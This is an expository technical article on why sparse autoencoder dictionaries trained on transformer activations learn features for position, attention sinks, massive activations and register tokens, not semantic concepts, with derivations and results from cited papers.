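# Telling Semantic Concepts from Positional and Architectural Artifacts in Sparse Dictionaries

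## Sparse dictionaries, position signals, attention sinks and register tokens

A sparse dictionary is a large set of directions, learned from a neural network's internal activations, such that each activation is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, use these dictionaries to split activations into parts that a person can examine one at a time. Each direction is called a feature, and to interpret one, a researcher typically collects the inputs on which it is most active and looks for what they share. If they are all passages about contract law, the feature is labeled "contract law". Several thousand such labels together look like a list of the concepts that the model represents.

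Some features in a sparse dictionary do not track semantic concepts. One may be active on whatever token comes first in a text, another on a few patches of blank sky. A semantic concept is a property of the input's content, such as a topic, an object or a relation, and a feature that tracks one continues to do so when the wording and position change. An artifact is a feature that a reader would take for a concept but whose activity comes from the model's architecture, the data and tokenizer, or the training of the dictionary. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "feature" only for structures that correspond to a human-interpretable concept. Studying artifacts requires a neutral definition, in which a feature is any dictionary entry, meaningful or not.

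### Tokens and the residual stream

Most of the evidence on artifacts comes from transformers, the architecture of current language models and many image models. A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2 7B has 32,000 entries. An embedding table maps each token to a vector, and the model passes these vectors through a stack of layers, keeping one vector per token. Vision transformers do the same with square patches of an image.

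Every layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, and the feed-forward block, or MLP, transforms each position's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector they received. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, which leaves out normalization, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

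This running sum is the residual stream, and each of its coordinates is a channel. Because blocks only add to the stream, a large value from an early block stays there until a later block adds its negative. Attention sinks depend on this property.

### The sparse autoencoder

The usual way to learn a sparse dictionary is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network whose encoder picks a few features and whose decoder rebuilds the activation from them. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, set out an early version at the AI company Anthropic. For an activation $x$, the encoder computes

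$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the decoder returns

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, a unit vector, and $f_i(x)$ is the feature's activation. The matrix $W_e$, the directions and the two bias vectors are learned during training. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512-neuron MLP of a one-layer transformer, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. The middle layers of the residual stream have since become the most studied site, according to Barez and colleagues.

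Training minimizes a reconstruction error plus a term that enforces sparsity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The second term is needed because a dictionary with more directions than the activation has dimensions can reconstruct any activation in infinitely many ways. Sparsity narrows the choice, and there are three common ways to enforce it.

The sum in the formula above is the L1 penalty. The number of active features (called L0) would measure sparsity more directly, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot use it. The directions need a fixed length because the SAE could otherwise halve the penalty by halving every activation and doubling every direction, with just as many features active. L1 also pushes every active coefficient toward zero, including those of features that are plainly present. This known side effect,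 called shrinkage, makes the reported strengths systematically too low, as *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out.

TopK drops the penalty and instead keeps the $k$ largest entries of the encoder's output, $a = W_e(x - b_d) + b_e$, setting the rest to zero. The value of $k$ is commonly between 32 and 150. Training no longer penalizes large activations, which removes the shrinkage. But a feature that stops reaching the top $k$ gets no gradient and can "die", so training usually adds an auxiliary loss to revive such features.

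JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold $\theta_i$:

$$f_i(x) = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{if } a_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The number of active features can then vary from token to token. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the method to Alibaba's Qwen3 models, penalizes the L0 count directly. The thresholds also have no usable gradient, so training uses an approximate one called a straight-through estimator.

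None of these objectives has a term for meaning. An SAE lowers its loss by reconstructing whatever is in the activations, and a transformer's activations contain much besides content, the simplest example being token position.

### How position enters a transformer

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. The score between position $t$ and position $s$ is the dot product of the query at $t$ with the key at $s$, divided by a constant. The softmax function turns the scores for position $t$ into positive weights that sum to one, and the head's output at $t$ is the weighted sum of the values. Shuffling the tokens that a head can attend to would not change this output, so designers have to supply position separately.

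GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, uses learned absolute position embeddings. It learns one vector for each position and adds it to the token's embedding before the first layer. The residual stream therefore starts as the sum of the two vectors, and a dictionary trained on it has to reconstruct both.

Rotary embeddings, which the Llama models use, add nothing to the stream. They act on queries and keys inside each attention head, turning pairs of coordinates through angles proportional to the token's position. If $R_t$ is the rotation for position $t$, the score between positions $t$ and $s$ becomes

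$$(R_t q)\cdot(R_s k) = q \cdot R_{s-t}\, k,$$

which depends on the distance between the two tokens and not on where the pair stands. The values stay unrotated. Position reaches the residual stream only indirectly, through the effect of distance on the attention weights.

The causal mask in language models also provides position information without an embedding. It sets the score of every future token to minus infinity, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The first token's attention weight on itself is therefore exactly one, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) observes that the whole attention block reduces to a fixed linear map for that token. The mask also affects later positions. In a head whose scores are all equal, the output at position $t$ is the mean of $t$ value vectors, and the first token's share of it is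 $1/t$. If the values are independent and average to zero, the typical length of that mean falls off as $1/\sqrt{t}$. A network could infer position from either quantity, and both exist whatever the weights have learned.

Vision transformers usually add absolute position embeddings to the patches at the input, much as GPT-2 does to tokens, but they apply no causal mask. The position signal lasts through to the output. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model to predict a patch's position in the image from the output of a 40-layer DINOv2, an image model from Meta. The prediction was exactly right for 41.7% of ordinary patches.

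### Attention sinks and massive activations

An attention sink is a token, often the first, that draws much attention from other tokens regardless of its content. Xiao and colleagues described the pattern in language models in 2023. In 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues tied it to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few channels of a few tokens' activations. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a 2026 survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues that covers more than 200 later studies, reports that in Llama and other widely used models the first token often receives more attention than any other token in 98% of heads. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) notes that sinks also form in sequences of random tokens, so they have little to do with meaning.

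Sun and colleagues give the most detailed current account, tracing the process through the Llama and Qwen model families. The causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so the early attention blocks treat it the same way in every prompt. In a trained model, this turns its vector toward one particular direction. Sun and colleagues tried every vocabulary item of seven models in first position. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items developed massive activations there, but they rarely did so later in a text. The few exceptions were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed during training. Full stops and newlines can develop massive activations in the same way, because early heads direct much of these tokens' attention to the tokens themselves, leaving them nearly as isolated as the first token. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*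 (2026) also finds sinks on commas and on function words such as "the" and "of".

An early feed-forward block then amplifies the vector. In Llama 2 7B it is the one in the second layer. For an affected channel $k$ and a normalized input $\tilde{h}$, Sun and colleagues approximate the block's output as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{h})_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde{h})^2 .$$

The factor $\lambda_k$ is very large for a few channels and ordinary for the rest, and those few channels share nearly the same trigger direction $s$. A token aligned with $s$ therefore activates all of them at once, in nearly fixed proportions.

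Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) corrected part of this derivation in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. The derivation assumes that the block's gating function passes its input through almost unchanged, which they found to be approximately true in only one of six models. They trace the trigger instead to a single input channel, which is channel 894 in Llama 3.2 1B. In one sequence of five random tokens, this channel had a value of 8.8 at the first token, while no other channel of that token reached 2. When they fed the block random vectors, massive activations appeared if channel 894 held the largest value, but not if channel 0 or channel 1742 did. The output still grows with the square of the trigger, as in the original derivation, but the two papers differ on what the trigger is. These experiments used meaningless inputs, so they are also good evidence that the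 trigger is not semantic.

Once written, the values persist because the middle blocks' contributions to the same channels are two to three orders of magnitude smaller. Near the end of the network, one or more blocks cancel the values by writing others of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately, block 4 of 64 writes the large values and block 62 cancels them.

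Normalization comes next. Before a block reads the stream, these models rescale each vector $h$ of $d$ channels to a fixed length:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}.$$

For example, a vector of 4,096 channels might have 2,000 in one channel, −1,000 in another and values of about 1 everywhere else. Its length is about 2,237, so normalization multiplies it by 64/2,237. The two large channels become 57 and −29, and the others shrink to about 0.03, which nearly erases whatever they encoded about the token. The large channels keep the same proportions from token to token, so any two tokens with massive activations look almost identical after normalization. Sun and colleagues measured cosine similarities close to 1 between them.

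The sink token's input is nearly constant, so its key is too. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so the softmax gives the sink much more weight than any other token. Other heads lack this alignment and spread their attention according to content.

Why would training produce heads like this? Attention weights must sum to one, even when no earlier token is relevant, and a head that should leave the stream alone still has to put its attention somewhere. A token with a value vector near zero is a safe place for it. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, describe sinks in the middle layers as approximate no-ops for this reason. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, give a bound. If a head puts at least $1-\epsilon$ of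 its attention on the sink and its output is no longer than $\delta$, then the sink's value vector satisfies

$$\lVert v_{\text{sink}} \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1 - \epsilon},$$

where $V$ is the length of the longest value vector. A head that places 95% of its attention on the sink and outputs exactly zero must have a sink value no longer than about 5% of $V$.

Sun and colleagues tested this reading by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. In the results below, the sink ratio measures how many attention heads concentrate on a sink, and perplexity measures prediction error (lower is better).

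| Change to the model or its training | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Normalized block outputs; input normalization only for queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| Bounded function on each channel instead of normalization | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Gate on each attention channel, dependent on the current input | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
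| Gate on each attention channel, the same for every input | 42.2% | 1,922 | 10.1 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

The gating results support the no-op account. Models hardly form sinks when a gate can switch a head off directly, but a gate that cannot respond to the input makes little difference. The last row is also consistent with this account. Sinks let a head ignore distant text when only nearby words matter, which is less useful in a model that never has to predict from a short context. The normalization rows show that sinks do not require massive activations, since the sink ratio stays high when the largest activation falls by more than 95%.

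An experiment by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues seems to point the other way. In a trained Llama 3 8B, they deleted the first feed-forward block's contribution to the beginning-of-sequence token. The massive activation never formed, and the share of heads with a sink at that token fell from between 85% and 100% to zero. The results are compatible because a model trained with massive activations relies on them for its sinks, while a model trained without them forms sinks in some other way. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) similarly concludes that there can be no single universal mechanism, because each component of the GPT-2 circuit is absent from some other model that still has sinks.

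It is less settled whether attention sinks or massive activations come first during training. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) argues that sinks come first, that they concentrate the training gradient on the first token, and that massive activations develop because they reduce that gradient. Its main evidence is that an intervention on the value vectors suppresses massive activations but leaves the sinks in place. For someone interpreting a dictionary, the order matters less than the fact that the middle layers of many language models contain a few enormous vectors at predictable positions, almost the same in every text.

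### High-norm patches and register tokens

Something similar happens in vision transformers. Darcet and colleagues measured the length, or norm, of the patch vectors that the largest DINOv2 model outputs. Most norms were below 100, but 2.37% exceeded 150. The high-norm patches separated from the others around layer 15 of 40, appeared only after the first third of training, and occurred only in the three largest of six model sizes. They tended to lie in uniform background, where neighbouring patches look much alike.

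Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models on the patch vectors to find out what information they held. High-norm patches held less local information than ordinary ones. Their position could be recovered in 22.8% of cases, against 41.7% for ordinary patches, and their pixels were harder to reconstruct. But they held more information about the whole image. A classifier given one randomly chosen patch vector identified the type of aircraft in a photograph with 79.1% accuracy if the patch was high-norm and 17.1% if it was ordinary. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet, a general benchmark of a thousand object classes (69.0% against 65.8%). Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models learn to recognize redundant patches, discard their local content and reuse them to store and process information about the whole image. A dictionary feature that is active on a patch of empty sky may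 therefore represent something about the whole image rather than the sky.

Darcet and colleagues added register tokens, extra input tokens with no image content, where the model could do this work instead. The model learns their starting values during training, processes them along with the patches, and discards them at the output. In DINOv2 and two other kinds of vision transformer, training with registers removed the extreme norms from the patches. A single register was enough to remove the visible artifacts from the attention maps, although the main experiments used four. They also tested a method that locates objects using patch vectors. On one benchmark, registers raised its score from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 but lowered it from 38.8 to 37.1 with OpenCLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions.

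Registers can also be added after training. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traced the outliers in one OpenCLIP model to fewer than ten neurons in a single feed-forward block. Editing the activations of these "register neurons" made high norms appear at any chosen patch, or in a blank token appended to the input. Classification accuracy held up when the outliers were moved to the blank token, but zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet dropped by about 20% when the neurons were set to zero, so the model needs the signal, though not on a patch.

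Fesser and colleagues found two kinds of attention sink in DINOv2. Some have value vectors less than a fifth as long as an ordinary token's, and heads that attend to them output almost nothing, like the no-op heads in language models. Others have values of ordinary size, and a head that attends to them adds nearly the same vector to every token. Fesser and colleagues call this broadcasting. Setting the sink's value to zero changed the final patch vectors little for no-op sinks and a lot for broadcasting sinks. Replacing a broadcasting sink's value with one from a different image had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary token's value, so in the heads tested, the shared vector was largely the same for all images.

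That is slightly at odds with the idea that these tokens store global image information. Both findings can hold, because a linear classifier shows what a token's vector contains, while a swap shows what particular heads use from it. Fesser and colleagues also found both kinds of sink in DINOv2 with registers, now mostly on the registers. Adding registers moves the computation but doesn't remove it, so a vision dictionary trained on all the tokens of such a model can still learn features for it.

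### Three senses of "artifact"

Papers on sparse dictionaries use the word "artifact" for at least three different things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

An artifact can be a real signal in the model that is not about content. For example, a feature may be active on the first token of every text because a massive activation occurs there. The feature reflects a real property of the network, but someone might mislabel it "news" if its top examples happened to be the openings of news articles. Such signals can be useful to the model, as the 20% loss in OpenCLIP shows for high-norm patches, but they are not always necessary. The language models that Sun and colleagues retrained predicted text about as well without massive activations, and those with input-dependent gates did so with very few sinks.

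The word "artifact" can also refer to a pattern that architecture and data produce without any learning. The causal mask forces the first token to attend only to itself, whether the network's weights are trained or random. An SAE trained on a random network could find a feature for the start of a text, and that feature would not be evidence that the network had learned anything about how texts begin.

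Finally, an artifact can be a by-product of training the dictionary, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes. In many language models, most of the variation in the activations lies along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). An SAE can reconstruct PC1 from several features that are each partly aligned with it, which the paper calls tiles. A second SAE trained on the same activations from a different random start nearly always learns different tiles, so the particular tiles depend on the training run even though PC1 is a property of the model.

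One cause can contribute to more than one of these. Massive activations make PC1 so dominant, which means a tile is a by-product of training caused by a real signal. Each kind still needs a different check. A second training run can expose a tile, and a dictionary trained on a random network can expose a pattern that needs no learning. A feature for the first token may well pass both checks, since it can recur in every run and depend on weights that only training produces. Detecting it requires changing the content of the input while keeping its position fixed, and seeing whether the feature's activation changes.

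## Why a sparse reconstruction objective spends features on these signals

An SAE's training objective has no term for meaning, but its two parts, squared error and a sparsity rule, influence which signals get features. Squared error gives a few very large vectors more weight than everything else in the activations, and the sparsity rule determines how many features share a signal and which directions they point in.

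### Squared error and the dominance factor

Squared error measures the size of a mistake in the activation, not its effect on the model's predictions. Reconstructing high-variance signals therefore reduces the error most, and massive activations have very high variance even though they are rare. Suppose 1.4% of tokens have a value of 3,000 along one direction, all other tokens have a value of 0 there, and the variance in all other directions totals 4,000. The variance along that one direction is 0.014 × 0.986 × 3,000², or about 124,000, which is 97% of the total. GPT-2 is close to this example. Delisle and Tan found unusually long vectors on 1.4% of its tokens, and PC1 accounted for 96.9% of the variance in its middle layer.

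The usual score for a dictionary is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the average squared error divided by the variance of the activations. To see what PC1 does to this score, split the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras, the squared lengths of the two parts add up:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert e\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert e_{\text{PC1}}\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert e_{\text{outside}}\rVert^2 .$$

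Let $w_1$ be PC1's share of the variance. Dividing by the total variance gives

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{outside}} .$$

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{outside}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w_1}.$$

Delisle and Tan call $1/(1-w_1)$ the dominance factor. When $w_1 = 0.97$, the factor is about 33, so an overall error of 0.42% corresponds to an error of about 14% outside PC1.

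The same formula describes the incentive during training. With $w_1 = 0.97$, explaining one more percentage point of PC1 lowers the loss as much as explaining 32 more points of the other components combined. A feature that slightly improves the reconstruction of PC1 can therefore lower the loss more than a feature for a topic.

Delisle and Tan measured both errors in nine language models, and the dominance factor predicted their ratio to within 0.2%. Four of the models show the range:

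| Model | PC1's share of variance | Unexplained overall | Unexplained outside PC1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.89% | 0.037% | 33.0% | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.85% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.74% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.29% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The Qwen dictionary is worse than the Gemma dictionary outside PC1, even though its overall score is 180 times better. Delisle and Tan call the variance outside PC1 "content variance", which is somewhat imprecise because position signals can also lie there.

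Image models have the same problem. In DINOv2-base, the first principal component (PC1) accounts for 96.2% of the variance across patches, and an SAE left 1.3% of the variance unexplained overall but 34.3% unexplained outside PC1. With register tokens, PC1's share fell to about 4% and the gap between the two unexplained fractions nearly disappeared.

Preprocessing can also remove most of the effect. OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries rescale every activation to a standard norm before encoding it. For one of them, the error outside PC1 is 10.9 times the overall error when measured on the original activations but only 1.03 times when measured on the rescaled ones. Qwen Scope, a set of dictionaries for Qwen models, was instead trained without activations that had extreme norms. On unfiltered text, the ratios are between 92 and 220 in the layers tested, and they drop to about 1.03 when the 0.8% of activations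 with the largest norms are removed. Interpreting a dictionary's overall score therefore requires knowing which activations it includes.

### Why PC1 has no unique sparse code

Squared error creates a strong incentive to reconstruct PC1, but it does not determine which features should do so. Let $v$ be a unit vector along PC1 and $u$ any unit vector perpendicular to it, and take two features

$$d_1 = 0.5\,v + 0.866\,u, \qquad d_2 = 0.5\,v - 0.866\,u .$$

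Both have length 1 and make an angle of 60° with PC1. If both have an activation of 100, the parts along $u$ cancel:

$$100\,d_1 + 100\,d_2 = 100\,v .$$

A single feature that points along $v$, with an activation of 100, gives the same result. TopK training doesn't favor either code, because its loss is the squared error, which is zero for both, and both fit easily within a limit of, say, 64 active features.

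There are infinitely many codes like the first one, because $u$ can be any direction perpendicular to $v$ and the angle can vary too. In GPT-2, whose residual stream has 768 channels, $u$ can lie anywhere in a 767-dimensional space. If a second training run settles on a direction $u'$ perpendicular to the first run's $u$, each of its features has a cosine similarity of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with each feature from the first run. Delisle and Tan count two features as the same if their similarity is at least 0.7, so none of these would match. They also prove that, however low the threshold, there are two dictionaries that both reconstruct the signal perfectly but in which no active feature of one has a similarity above the threshold with any active feature of the other. Three dimensions, four features and a budget of two are enough for this to happen.

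If only $d_2$ is deleted, the reconstruction is 100 $d_1$, or 50 $v$ + 86.6 $u$. It falls 50 short along PC1 and is off by 86.6 along $u$, where the original activation had no component. Deleting both features leaves an error of 100 along PC1 and none along $u$. The error has length 100 in both cases, so removing one feature produces as large an error as removing the whole signal, mostly in an unrelated direction. The error from removing one feature grows as the features become less aligned with PC1. If they are only 10% aligned, each needs an activation of 500, and deleting one leaves an error five times as long as the signal.

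Researchers often rank features by ablation, setting each feature to zero and measuring how much the model's predictions get worse. A tile can rank near the top because removing it exposes the other tiles' unwanted components, even if the model doesn't use the tile's direction. Delisle and Tan found support for this in four models, where removing only the parts of the top features outside PC1 reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage from removing those features entirely.

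An L1 penalty favors the aligned feature, whose activation is 100, over the two-feature code, whose activations sum to 200. In general, two features at an angle $\theta$ to PC1 need a total activation of $100/\cos\theta$, which is smallest when $\theta$ is zero. By the triangle inequality, the activations of any number of features must sum to at least the length of the vector they reconstruct, and they reach that minimum only if every active feature points in the vector's direction.

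A penalty on the number of active features would also favor the aligned code, but that number stays at two for every angle above zero, while the L1 penalty falls steadily as the features turn toward PC1.

These calculations treat PC1 in isolation, but a real activation also contains other things. A second feature takes up a slot that could have gone to content, but its component along $u$ may also help reconstruct some of that content. Some evidence suggests that tiles are useful in this way. When Delisle and Tan started GPT-2 dictionaries with one feature already aligned with PC1, nearly all the tiles disappeared, but the unexplained variance outside PC1 rose from 14.9% to 16.5%. By contrast, adding an L1 penalty to TopK made 95% of the top features recur between runs with almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

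### Opposite features for a single axis

Most SAEs allow only non-negative activations, so each feature can move the reconstruction away from the decoder's bias in only one direction. If a signal varies in both directions from the bias, the dictionary needs two features that point in opposite directions.

Training can move the bias to one end of a signal's range, so that the signal varies in only one direction from it. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives when two features are better than one, assuming an L1 penalty and a signal along a single line. When reconstruction is nearly perfect, the penalty is the average distance between the data and the bias, which is smallest when the bias is at the median. If a signal is at its minimum on more than half of all tokens, the median is that minimum, so every other value lies on one side of it and one feature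 is enough. Otherwise, the median lies inside the signal's range, and the best code has two opposite features.

Suppose a signal is 0 on 70% of tokens and 10 on the rest. With the bias at 0, one feature reconstructs it with an average activation of 3, and any other bias would require more total activation. If the signal is instead spread evenly between −10 and 10, one feature could still reconstruct it with the bias at −10, but its average activation would be 10. With the bias at 0, two opposite features have a combined average activation of only 5. Dorrell also shows that a third feature never helps, even if some tokens form a separate cluster at very high values.

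By this rule, a massive activation that occurs on a few percent of tokens should need only one feature under an L1 penalty. Signals that vary on most tokens should produce opposite pairs, with each member active on at most half of the tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues observed this pattern in dictionaries for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). They checked whether each dense feature, meaning one active on more than 10% of tokens, had a partner with nearly opposite encoder and decoder weights. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens had such a partner. One pair reconstructed most of PC1 in Gemma 2 2B, where PC1 is less dominant than in GPT-2.

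In a count of concepts, a pair is one variable that takes up two dictionary entries. The two features have no tokens in common, so their top examples will look unrelated, and someone who labels them separately may not notice that they are two ends of one scale. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that using a separate feature for each end doubles the number of features used for every two-sided axis.

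Allowing negative activations removes the need for opposite pairs. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes keeping the $k$ activations with the largest absolute values, and Dorrell notes that the pairs disappear under this rule. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), however, the signed version reconstructed the activations of Pythia-160M and DINOv2 less accurately than ordinary TopK. Earlier work had found the opposite, and the paper suggests that differences in training could be responsible.

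### Continuous quantities become overlapping ranges

Position is harder to represent than a signal that lies along a single axis, because the vectors for successive positions usually trace a curve. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, studied the simplest curve, a circle. They trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points spread around it, and each feature ended up covering one arc.

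The L1 penalty explains why. Four features, pointing up, down, left and right, are enough to reconstruct every point on a circle of radius 1. But a point halfway between "up" and "right" needs an activation of 0.71 on both, for a total of 1.41, while a feature pointing straight at it would need only 1. With $n$ evenly spaced features, the most expensive points need a total activation of

$$\frac{1}{\cos(180^\circ/n)},$$

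which is 1.41 for 4 features, 1.08 for 8 and 1.01 for 24. Each additional feature lowers the penalty, though by less and less. This is the same $1/\cos\theta$ that favored a single aligned feature for PC1. The penalty favors features that point directly at the data. A straight line has only one or two such directions, but a curve has infinitely many. Dorrell takes this to its limit and shows that a wide enough dictionary can reach the optimum with one feature for every distinct direction in which data lie from the bias.

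Chughtai and Lau (2024), in *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, found such ranges in a dictionary trained on the input to GPT-2's first layer, which is the sum of the token and position embeddings. Before the ReLU, the value of each positional feature varies with position almost like a sine wave. Only one crest rises above zero within the 128 positions used in training, so the feature is active over only one stretch of positions.

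The dictionary does not have a separate feature for every position. Chughtai and Lau point out that the vectors of neighboring positions are very similar, so separate features would be nearly redundant. By the circle formula, if two features have a cosine similarity of 0.98, a position halfway between them needs only 0.5% more activation than it would with its own feature. The embeddings of the first few positions are further apart, and these positions do get their own features.

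Positional features do not require learned position embeddings. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes ten features in a language model that track the number of characters so far in the current line, which the model has to compute. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, and the ranges get wider at higher counts.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two ways a dictionary can represent a curve. A small, fixed group of features can span the space that contains it, as the four features do for the circle, or many features can each cover a local piece. In synthetic data, the compact solution was most common with about four active features per input, and both smaller and larger budgets made it worse. In dictionaries for real language models, they mostly found an inefficient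 mixture of the two. Both this paper and the one by Michaud and colleagues call the local solution "tiling", but its pieces are active on different inputs, while the tiles of PC1 are active together and rebuild one straight line.

A feature that covers a limited range of positions is as easy to mislabel as a feature for the first token. One active between positions 40 and 60 could be labeled a "quotation" feature if the first quotation in the sampled texts tends to fall there. The boundaries between these ranges are also partly arbitrary, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason different training runs produce different features.

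A continuous quantity could in principle take up a large part of a dictionary. Michaud and colleagues model training as a series of choices in which each new feature goes where its frequency multiplied by the amount it reduces the loss is largest. Every token has a position, so another positional feature that lowers the average loss by 0.01 would be chosen over a feature for a concept that occurs on one token in a thousand, even if the concept feature lowered the loss on that token by 1. In one simulation with a single very common continuous quantity, a dictionary of 100 million features represented only 3 million distinct things.

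Michaud and colleagues do not claim that this happens in practice. When the points in their toy data varied in distance from the center as well as in angle, the SAEs stopped adding features early. Only about 50 of the GPT-2 dictionary's 24,576 features were positional, which is also reassuring.

### Stable cues and high-dimensional variation

The arguments so far concern large or very common signals. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, prove a result that does not depend on a signal being unusually large. They consider a behavior, such as step-by-step reasoning, that usually comes with a fixed cue, such as the word "wait". The cue looks the same every time, while the rest of the behavior varies with the phrasing, the order of the steps and so on. They model the activation as

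$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g .$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of the cue and $a$ is its strength. The random vector $g$ represents the variation and lies in the span of $m$ directions that are perpendicular to $v_1$ and to one another. Its coordinate along each of these directions is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance $1/m$, so the average squared length of $g$ is 1.

They also assume a perfect dictionary, with one feature for $v_1$ and one for each of the $m$ other directions. Without a sparsity penalty, it would reconstruct $h$ exactly. Any loss must therefore come from the penalty, and not from missing or badly placed features. The code $z$, which may contain negative values, minimizes

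$$\lVert h - Wz \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i| ,$$

where the columns of $W$ are the features. Because the features are perpendicular, each coordinate can be solved separately. The solution moves every coordinate toward zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets it to exactly zero if it was smaller than that.

The cue is a single coordinate of size $a$, so it comes out as $a - \lambda/2$ no matter how large $m$ is. The variation has the same total size in every case, but a larger $m$ divides it into smaller coordinates, and more of them fall below the threshold. The theorem puts a limit on the average squared length that survives:

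$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_{\text{variation}} \rVert^2 \;\le\; b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{t}, \qquad t = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}.$$

For example, let the cue and the variation be equally strong, with $a = b = 1$, and let $\lambda = 0.4$, so that the threshold is 0.2. The proof also contains an exact formula, which shows how loose the bound is:

| | 25 dimensions | 400 dimensions |
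|---|---|---|
| Typical size of one coordinate of the variation | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| $t$ | 1 | 4 |
| Variation kept, upper bound | 48% | 0.007% |
| Variation kept, exact | 15% | 0.0006% |
| Cue kept | 64% | 64% |

The percentages refer to squared length. In 400 dimensions, a coordinate has to be four standard deviations from zero to be kept, which happens about once in 16,000 cases. The code then contains almost nothing but the cue, even though the cue made up only half of the original signal.

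Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK, but it is much weaker. If $K$ features can be active, the share of the variation that survives is at most

$$\frac{K}{m}\,\big(2\ln(2m) + 2\big).$$

With $K = 32$ and $m = 400$, the bound is 123%, which is uninformative because a share cannot exceed 100%. The 32 largest of 400 such coordinates actually contain about 38% of the variation. With $m = 4{,}000$, close to the full width of the residual stream in a 7-billion-parameter model, the bound is 16% and the actual share is about 7%. TopK therefore also favors the cue, but much less strongly than the L1 penalty does in this example.

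Signals from attention sinks fit the model even better than words like "wait", for which it was built. A massive activation is nearly the same vector in every text and is far above any plausible threshold. A token's position is also a low-dimensional signal that recurs in every text. If a behavior tends to occur near the start of a document, a dictionary could represent the position clearly and lose most of the behavior.

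Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out a good deal. It has a fixed dictionary and an ideal encoder, while a real SAE must learn both. A real dictionary also has many more features than dimensions, so it could assign features to common combinations, such as a typical way of setting out a proof. Evenly spread random variation has no common combinations, which makes it the hardest case for a sparse code. Behavior that no single feature tracks may still be present across many features.

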